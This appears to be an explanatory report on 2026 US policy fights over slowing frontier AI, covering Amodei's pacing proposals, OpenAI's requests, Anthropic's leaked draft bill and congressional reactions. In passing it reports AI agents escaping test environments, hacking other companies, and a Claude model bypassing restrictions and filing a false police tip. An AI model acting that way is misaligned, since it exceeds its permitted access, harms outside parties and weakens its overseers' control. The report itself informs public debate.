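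The signatories' only request was that the US government back work with other countries on tools, both technical and political, that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping their progress. One such tool might be a way for outsiders to check whether a company is keeping to an agreed limit on training.

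They wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They addressed the request to the government in general and did not propose a threshold, a regulator or a bill. The president could have started much of the work, such as research and talks with other countries, without a new law. Congress would have been needed mainly to provide funding.

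The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total later rose to 1,386. The signers included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

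The signers were volunteers and a small share of the companies' workforce, so their number does not show what most employees think. The seniority of some signers is more significant, since they help decide how fast their companies move. The wording was mild enough for people with quite different views to sign. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, thought companies had to coordinate to slow down "to survive", while others may have wanted only more research into how a slowdown could work.

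### Amodei's September plan

On September 12 Amodei went further and asked for a slowdown to begin. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because models were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a more capable group of AI agents with the same faults as those in the Hugging Face incident could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

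Researchers had called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thought this had made little sense. Models were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or carry out a cyberattack, so developers could not have learned much about those problems. He compared studying them in such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models had become useful to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on safety.

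His plan had three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while dealing with the difficulty of checking compliance.

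Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second is harder because competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law. Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The proposed Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would partly address this by exempting joint delays of high-risk models from antitrust law.

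In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, doubted that the evaluators would be a meaningful check. He pointed out that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic might depend on the company for access, or earn far less than its engineers and eventually apply for a job there. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. A legal mandate would fix the access problem, but it would not fix the pay problem unless the law also funded the evaluators independently.

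### Five principles for a federal law

Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which summarizes them as follows:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer assesses a frontier model when it starts training the model or using it internally, as well as at release, and discloses serious incidents.
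2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed third parties test the model, with power to block its release or its internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A developer waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once a model reaches a set capability threshold, the developer cannot train or deploy it without matching gains in safety and security.

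In June Amodei focused on the release of models. In November he also wanted rules for what happens inside the company, because a developer can use a model to build its successor without releasing either. An aviation-style test before release could come too late to stop that.

The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days. A developer that finished training a model on March 1 could not use it to improve a successor until April 30 under the shorter wait, or May 30 under the longer one. This might matter, for example, if the next model takes six months to develop and each later model takes half as long as the one before because AI does more of the research.

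| | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new model | 6 months | 6.5 months | 9 months |
| Second | 3 months | 3.5 months | 6 months |
| Third | 1.5 months | 2 months | 4.5 months |
| Fourth | 0.75 months | 1.25 months | 3.75 months |
| Total | 11.25 months | 13.25 months | 23.25 months |

The 90-day wait makes the first model take one and a half times as long, and the fourth five times as long. A developer could produce at most about four such models a year, however fast the research became. The example exaggerates the delay because it assumes that all work on the successor stops during the wait, when people and older models could continue it. A developer might also avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps, none of them "significant", so legislators would need a way to measure the total improvement.

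Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exception for safety and security work. It also postponed pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It said it would hold back general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and that it was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security. Parekh notes that Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

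Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He thought companies that complied with it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. His position on state law was stronger than the one in the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in October.

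### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI had further to move, since Altman had told senators in 2025 that a European-style approval system would be "disastrous". On September 9, 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the requirements he wanted:

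- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents
- monitoring for misaligned models, meaning those that pursue goals their developers did not intend
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
- alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment.

The last item is the hardest to reconcile with Altman's 2025 testimony. It would formalize what developers already do if they decide for themselves whether a model has passed, but it would be a form of government approval if a regulator decides.

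Lehane also described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states build a shared set of rules that Congress later adopts. OpenAI backed four California bills, two of which Governor Newsom had just signed. The company had previously supported federal relief from state AI laws, so this was another reversal. It may have concluded that Congress was unlikely to override the states soon and that similar state laws were the next best option.

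OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). It also endorsed a measure, apparently the FRONTIER Act, that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). If so, OpenAI is an exception, since developers have generally said little about the bill.

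Altman said in mid-September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and he also stressed that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*). Later that month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. But according to OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, its first goal was still to build "an automated AI researcher", the technology whose use Amodei wanted to slow.

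In October, Altman told employees about three ways the industry might safely develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*). Governments could create an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the leading laboratories could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop all the others. He preferred an inspection agency and opposed letting one company take control. But he said OpenAI must not fall behind while everyone negotiated, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026).

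Altman made his most ambitious public request on November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

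They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Developers can calculate it with little computation, and it could help define a "significantly more capable" model for Amodei's speed limit. But it is an imperfect measure of danger, because two models might predict text equally well even though one had much more training in hacking.

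Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Members of Congress would have to settle all three before turning the idea into a bill. OpenAI had at least accepted in an earlier policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that cooperation among laboratories would need government measures to "shift incentives" and help with monitoring.

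OpenAI firmly opposed one kind of slowdown, a moratorium on data centers. In a memo about the 2028 election, Lehane warned politicians that supporting one could become the equivalent of voting for the Iraq war in 2002 (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*). A moratorium would be fairly easy to enforce, since large data centers are hard to hide. But it would limit the computing power available for existing products, so OpenAI would lose sales as well as research time.

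### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google was sympathetic but less specific, and does not appear to have endorsed a particular speed limit. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wanted a body to review models before launch, and he supported Amodei's September essay within hours. Huxiu reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were setting up a frontier standards body, expected around the end of 2026, but disagreed over whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

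Meta's leaders were divided. On the day its chief scientist signed the July statement, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Meta had just joined Nvidia and Microsoft in promoting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, so a law that lets officials reverse a release would be particularly awkward for companies that favor open weights.

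Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's essay in September, although in May he had helped persuade Trump to drop a 90-day review window. SpaceX's AI division does not appear to have published its own proposal, and Musk's approval of the essay as chief executive commits the company to little. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supported the essay, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of these companies and could lose business if they trained fewer models.

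### Why a company might race and still ask for a limit

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In an example with two companies and invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better, each company chooses to pace or race without knowing what the other will do.

| | Company B paces | Company B races |
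|---|---|---|
| **Company A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paced.

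If the government fines a company 0.5 for racing, the company still does better by racing than by pacing. It gets 3.5 instead of 3 if the other company paces, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other races. With a fine of 1.5, a company that races gets 2.5 instead of 3, or 0.5 instead of 1, so both companies pace. The threshold is a fine of exactly 1, the amount a company gains by racing. Above that, each company does better by pacing whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

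Altman can sincerely ask for a limit while telling employees that OpenAI must keep up, because a company can prefer that every company slow down and still refuse to go first. For the same reason, a voluntary accord such as the one that six companies signed with Trump in September is unlikely to be enough. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that the accord provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, so a company that races faces no government fine under it.

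The game leaves out several things that legislators would have to consider. It assumes that the government always catches a company that races. If inspectors had only a one in four chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed 4 to have the same effect. A company training in secret might also gain an irreversible lead before anyone fined it.

Foreign developers would complicate the calculation further. Suppose a Chinese developer gained ground while both American companies paced, reducing each company's payoff by 1.5. They would get 1.5 each for pacing together, less than the 2 they would get by racing. A large enough fine could still keep them from racing, but they would have good reason to lobby against it.

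Real companies also compete repeatedly. A company that races today gains 1, but if its rival responds by racing from then on, the first company loses 1 in every later round. Companies that expect to compete for many years might therefore slow down without a law, if each can see what the other is doing. Recursive self-improvement makes this less likely, because a company that believes the first to automate research will stay ahead permanently has little reason to care about later rounds.

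The numbers also cover only the companies' interests. People with no stake in either company would share the risk of an accident, so a pace that suits both developers could still be too fast for everyone else.

### Could the companies slow down by themselves?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July statement by saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, made much the same point about Altman. A company that thinks its product could be catastrophic does not need legislation in order to stop.

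The companies reply that a less careful rival would replace any developer that stopped. The events of the autumn only partly support this. Anthropic delayed a model by at least six weeks and OpenAI paused its most advanced training, so each could slow down somewhat on its own. Amodei also argues that good conduct brings rewards that the game omits. He says that when new employees tell rivals they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, those rivals become more interested in the practice.

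But the small size of these steps suggests that competition does keep the companies from slowing down more. Anthropic's own wait of 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require. He considers six weeks a long delay because the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company may be able to pause briefly on its own but not for as long as it thinks necessary, and a law could require the longer pause.

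Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but he has a more basic objection to Anthropic's reason for competing at the frontier. Anthropic says it does so to pull others toward better safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that competing also encourages them to build superintelligence faster. He believes even the best practices are inadequate, so he doesn't think a race to adopt them justifies the added speed.

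### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Critics of the July statement suspected the largest companies of trying to protect themselves from competitors. Karpf made a similar case against Amodei in September, arguing that Anthropic was winning and that its proposals would require others to adopt testing and auditing it already had. Amodei gave this argument some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", because a leading company has reason to favor a slowdown that preserves its lead.

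Whether the leader would benefit depends on the rule. If every company had to stop training on the same day, Anthropic would keep its lead for as long as the freeze lasted. A fixed limit on capability could let rivals catch up, because a leader four months ahead would reach it first and have to wait. Amodei's speed limit would also restrict the developer with the newest model first. Expensive tests and security requirements are probably the greater danger to competition, because a large company can afford them more easily. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies near the frontier, but a well-funded newcomer would have to meet them just as it became a serious competitor.

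Anthropic's public offering gave critics another reason for suspicion. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but wrote that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". A warning that a product may soon transform the world can also attract investors. When Amodei announced his delays on November 30, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading to $98.85, above the offering price of $83. The reason is unclear from one morning's trading. Buyers may have liked the caution, or taken the essay as a sign that the company's next model would be very powerful.

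Amodei gave senators similar warnings in 2023, long before Anthropic sold shares to the public, so the offering cannot explain his views. It could still influence which remedies he chooses. Delaying a model costs money, but a permanent halt, which he rejects as infeasible and undesirable, would cost much more. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Investors and employees with shares would have a strong interest in the company not reaching that conclusion.

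Many people who did not doubt Amodei's motives were still unpersuaded. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the November proposals.

### Would China wait?

The economist Christian Catalini responded to the July statement by asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The US could not fine a Chinese developer, and China's government might welcome the chance to catch up.

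One reply is that China's progress depends partly on America's. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to steal or to learn from through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This reply becomes weaker as Chinese companies make more discoveries of their own and follow American companies less.

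Amodei relies more on the existing lead, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that. But if a company trained a significantly better model twice a year, the waits would add up to four to six months a year. The lead would shrink by less than that because other research could continue, but the United States could still use up much of it within a year or two unless China slowed as well.

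He therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports alongside the speed limit, to make it harder for China to use the time. This could make an agreement more difficult, since he would be asking China to limit its AI while the United States restricted its supply of chips. It could also give China a reason to negotiate, if the offer included relief from the controls. The two governments had begun with a much easier goal, a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. Amodei praised the White House for its steps toward one, but a hotline would not commit either country to train its models more slowly.

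## Anthropic's draft bill and the reaction of members

In his November essay, Amodei described a federal AI law as a minimum that states could exceed. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had been circulating a bill in Congress that would have stopped states from enforcing several kinds of AI law. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026, while the company was preparing to go public.

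Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the fullest explanation in a statement that *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. He said policymakers had wanted to know what the company's June proposals would look like as a bill, so Anthropic wrote one and shared it with "a small number of congressional offices" that were working on the subject. He did not name the offices. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's September essay were too new to put into legal language.

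Amodei gave his own account on December 7. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he had not read the draft. He said his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document, and that the preemption language was too broad. The admission was candid but awkward for Anthropic, because an aide who receives a finished bill from a company's lobbyists will naturally assume that the chief executive supports it. Mowshowitz adds that circulating a bill shows members what a company would settle for, which makes it harder for the company to ask for more later.

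### What the draft would have done

The draft dealt with three dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. It allowed the government to block a model only if one of these dangers posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that these thresholds match California's.

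For Corvane, the hypothetical company used earlier to illustrate the FRONTIER Act, the process would work as follows:

1. Corvane hires an outside evaluator that has registered with the Commerce Department. The evaluator certifies its own fitness for the work. Corvane can pay it, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.
2. The evaluator assesses Corvane's models and practices. If it finds an imminent risk, it has 72 hours to tell Commerce.
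3. Commerce decides whether to act. It cannot suspend the model itself, so it has to petition a federal court and make a detailed case of its own, separate from the evaluator's.
4. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It must also consider how an order would harm Corvane, its users and the public.

A court reviewing an agency's technical findings usually asks whether the evidence reasonably supports them. The words "without deference" in Anthropic's draft would instead require a judge, who might know nothing about machine learning, to decide from scratch whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

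The draft would also have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier developers. These laws include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still have enforced laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, and people could still have sued developers under state common law.

### The criticism from safety advocates

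Hashim compared the draft with the July version of the FRONTIER Act and found it much weaker. Both bills would have required outside evaluators, but the FRONTIER Act would have had Commerce license them and allowed it to revoke those licenses. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Licensed evaluators would face some of the same pressure, but the threat of losing a license would give them a reason to resist.

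Anthropic's draft would also have made it harder to block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model first and defend the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, the Secretary would have had to defend the decision to a judge before suspending the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it directed judges to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. This omission may matter less than he suggests, because Commerce's petition would be about that harm and a judge could hardly ignore it, but a developer's lawyers would still cite the instruction.

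Calvin's other objection is harder to answer. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law.

Hashim also criticized the draft as rigid. Under it, Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. This fits badly with what Anthropic's own leaders have said about the pace of AI. Jack Clark had recently said that AI might fully automate the research needed to build its successors in 2027, and Amodei's main complaint in June was that legislation moves too slowly for AI.

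The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praised its provisions on companies' security, failures of containment and the risks of automated AI research. The July bill did not specifically cover containment. But under Anthropic's draft, a self-certified evaluator would have checked whether the containment was adequate.

### Anthropic's reply

Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that Congress should guard against its abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about this after losing two of its models to export controls in June. Requiring a judge to approve each order provides some protection, because an official with a grudge would need evidence.

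Cimino compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace law is tougher than the comparison suggests. It lets the Labor Department ask a judge for a temporary order without first notifying the employer, though such an order lasts at most five days. He also thought the analogy understated the danger, since a workplace accident does not threaten everyone and a loss of control over AI might be permanent.

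A simple calculation shows why they might disagree. Suppose that suspending a model costs its developer and users $50 million a day, that Commerce thinks there is a 10% chance the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 1% chance each day of causing a disaster.

| Damage from the disaster | Expected damage per day if the model stays available | Cost per day of suspending it |
|---|---|---|
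| $1 billion | $1 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |

At the draft's minimum of $1 billion, it would be better to keep the model available while a judge studies the evidence, but at $100 billion it would be better to suspend it immediately. This calculation leaves out the possibility that officials are acting in bad faith, which was Cimino's concern. Mowshowitz accepted that this danger was real but thought Anthropic had put its business interests first.

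The argument about abuse also has a problem. Stanciuc reports that the draft would have barred every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls." Perhaps the bar covered only suspensions over catastrophic risk. If so, the administration could still have used export controls against Anthropic, as it did in June, and the court procedure would not have protected the company from the action it had most reason to fear. A broader bar would have protected Anthropic better but also removed a tool the government could use against a dangerous model.

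Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough". He said the new wording would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He was less definite about the procedure for blocking models and the threshold of 50 casualties, but offered to keep discussing them.

He also said the draft included preemption because some members had deep reservations about any AI law that did not constrain regulation at the state or federal level. In June, Quartz reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. At the time, Congress was negotiating a deal to trade preemption for online safety legislation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous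 AI deployments*. Anthropic therefore had a practical reason to show what narrow preemption might look like. But the draft was weaker than the company's proposal, so by Anthropic's own test it should have left state laws in place.

### Drafting as a legislative subsidy

Companies and interest groups often write text for members of Congress. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, argues that members agree with far more causes than they have time to work on. A lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence and draft text therefore helps an ally do more for a cause they share. This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with members who already agree with them. Two older theories, that lobbyists buy votes with donations and that they change members' minds with information, don't explain this well.

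Suppose an office has 60 hours of staff time and needs 10 hours to write each section of a bill. It plans two sections of an AI bill and four of a veterans' bill. If a company supplies the two AI sections, the office can still write six of its own, perhaps one for AI and five for veterans. The company then gets three AI sections instead of two, and the veterans' bill also gains a section. The company has little reason to send its text to a member who doesn't want an AI bill, because that member wouldn't use it.

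This theory predicts that Anthropic would give its draft to a few sympathetic offices that wanted to work on AI safety but lacked the time or knowledge. Cimino's account fits this prediction well. Congress is also short of technical help. Its lawyers turn members' ideas into legal language, but in 1995 it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology. A member who wants to know how to test a model for hacking skills may have to ask someone who builds models.

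However, almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic. Outsiders do not know which offices received the draft, so they cannot tell whether those offices already shared its aims. Cimino's explanation for the preemption also fits the theory poorly. He described it partly as a way to win over members reluctant to support a safety law, which is closer to bargaining than to helping an ally.

### Drafting as regulatory capture

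The economist George Stigler offered a less friendly explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit." A rule that keeps out competitors may earn a few companies a lot of money while costing each consumer very little, so the companies have far more reason to lobby. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where more farmers used trucks and where trucks were less of a threat to railroads.

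Capture theory predicts that Anthropic would propose rules that protected it from competitors. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argued that the company needed AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue kept growing extremely fast. The draft gives this version of the theory little support, because cheap evaluators who certify themselves would burden a new competitor less than licensed ones would. A company that mainly wanted to keep newcomers out should have preferred the FRONTIER Act's licensing.

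Capture can also produce rules too weak to trouble the companies they cover. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry might capture American regulation and what the results would look like. The experts worried mostly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others. They most often mentioned these channels of influence:

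| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influencing which problems policymakers discuss) | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influencing researchers, for example through funding) | 10 |
| Information management (controlling what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Anthropic's draft matches the fear of weak regulation fairly well, since it would have replaced state rules with federal ones that Commerce could not strengthen or easily enforce. But the study is a small survey of expert opinion from before these events. Its counts reflect which channels the experts considered important and don't measure how often those channels changed a law.

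In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of AI researchers at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. This shows that the industry has access to the academics who advise governments, but not that the money changes their advice.

Members' use of Anthropic's text is the best test of the subsidy and capture theories. The subsidy theory fits if sympathetic members kept the security provisions and dropped the preemption, while capture is a better explanation if they accepted limits on state law that they would otherwise have rejected. By early December there was little sign of capture. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act moved away from preemption, and Anthropic had disowned its own wording.

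Two senators saw clearer signs of capture in the executive branch. On October 5, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and other officials about changes to Trump's June order before he signed it. 李 summarizes the letter in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*. A May draft would have required 60 days of government testing, then 75 days of limited release, and let the government stop a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The senators cited press reports that officials made the system voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected.

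If the reports are right, Anthropic helped defeat a mandatory system in May and then criticized Trump's order in June for not being mandatory. It may have objected to the review's length or the officials in charge while still wanting mandatory testing in some other form. The senators asked for the earlier drafts, meeting records and the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire by October 19. Those documents would be much better evidence of capture than inferences from the finished order.

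### Letters and public quarrels

Members had been demanding answers from the companies since the summer. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate inquiries about its attack on Hugging Face (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). On August 10, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led two letters to OpenAI and Anthropic asking how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. Fifty-one House Democrats signed them and called for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

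Both companies replied with some information. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Representative Casar complains that neither had been as open as requested in the letters. As the minority party, House Democrats could not issue subpoenas, so the companies could largely decide how much to disclose.

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made the opposite complaint in an October 5 letter, accusing Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing commentary". He cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie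 Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue.

Moreno had found a real tension, but his remedy was for Amodei to talk more about how AI could improve lives and strengthen national security. That was odd, because a company selling shares has a legal duty to tell investors about serious risks, and investors would be worse off if its chief executive kept quiet about a danger he believed in. The stronger form of Moreno's question is why Anthropic continues to build the technology at all, which critics of Amodei's September essay also asked.

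Three other members criticized the industry in *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said the companies were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in selling AI to the public, and that he found it hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, objected that executives like Altman wanted people to accept some bad outcomes in return for the benefits. "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe," he said. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money and data centers.

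These criticisms would lead to different policies. Curtis described poor salesmanship, which a company could fix without a new law. Khanna wanted to take safety decisions away from executives, which would require regulation. Murphy also talked about protecting workers and children, goals that overlap only partly with Anthropic's draft, which addresses catastrophic risks.

OpenAI replied to Curi that it had engaged with both parties, the administration and state governments, and was talking to people around the country about AI's benefits. It did not answer Khanna's point about who should decide. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, called OpenAI's policy proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to block states from regulating, although it had backed several state bills in California.

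### The incidents on government websites

A dispute over disclosure damaged Anthropic's standing just before the draft leaked. On October 9, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including federal agency sites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

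In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Curi reports that Amodei attended Trump's gathering in late September without mentioning the incidents. Anthropic told federal officials on Thursday, October 8, and published its account the following evening. An unnamed official accused the company of "hiding the ball." Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

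The accusation depends on what Amodei knew when he met Trump, which is not clear from either statement. Anthropic had some reason to finish its reviews first, since an early report might have been wrong. But it could have told the agencies that it was investigating their websites and sent the details later. A Friday evening announcement also attracts less attention. Curi found that regulators were unsure whether the companies regularly published then as a deliberate tactic or because their teams were inexperienced.

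The laws and bills under discussion might not have required an earlier report. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a false tip in a spam folder would be unlikely to qualify. The 72-hour deadline in Anthropic's draft applied to evaluators who found an imminent catastrophic risk. A rule that covers only disasters would leave out small failures that show how a model behaves when it meets an obstacle.

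The administration responded before Congress could. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported the White House's new demand for incident reports on the day Anthropic published its account. Two weeks later, Trump's Super Intelligence Force was still developing the reporting process with Anthropic's help, and companies complained that the process was unclear. Anthropic also strengthened its own monitoring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If the classifier flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

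### Working relationships

Companies' less public contacts with Congress are harder to document, but some are on the record. Amodei offered senators private briefings in 2023, and both he and Cimino confirmed that Anthropic had supplied draft text to congressional offices. The company had similarly sent California legislators detailed amendments to SB 1047 in 2024. The bill's sponsor adopted several of them, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. That letter was public, so anyone could compare what the company requested with what it got, which was not possible with the federal draft until Politico published it.

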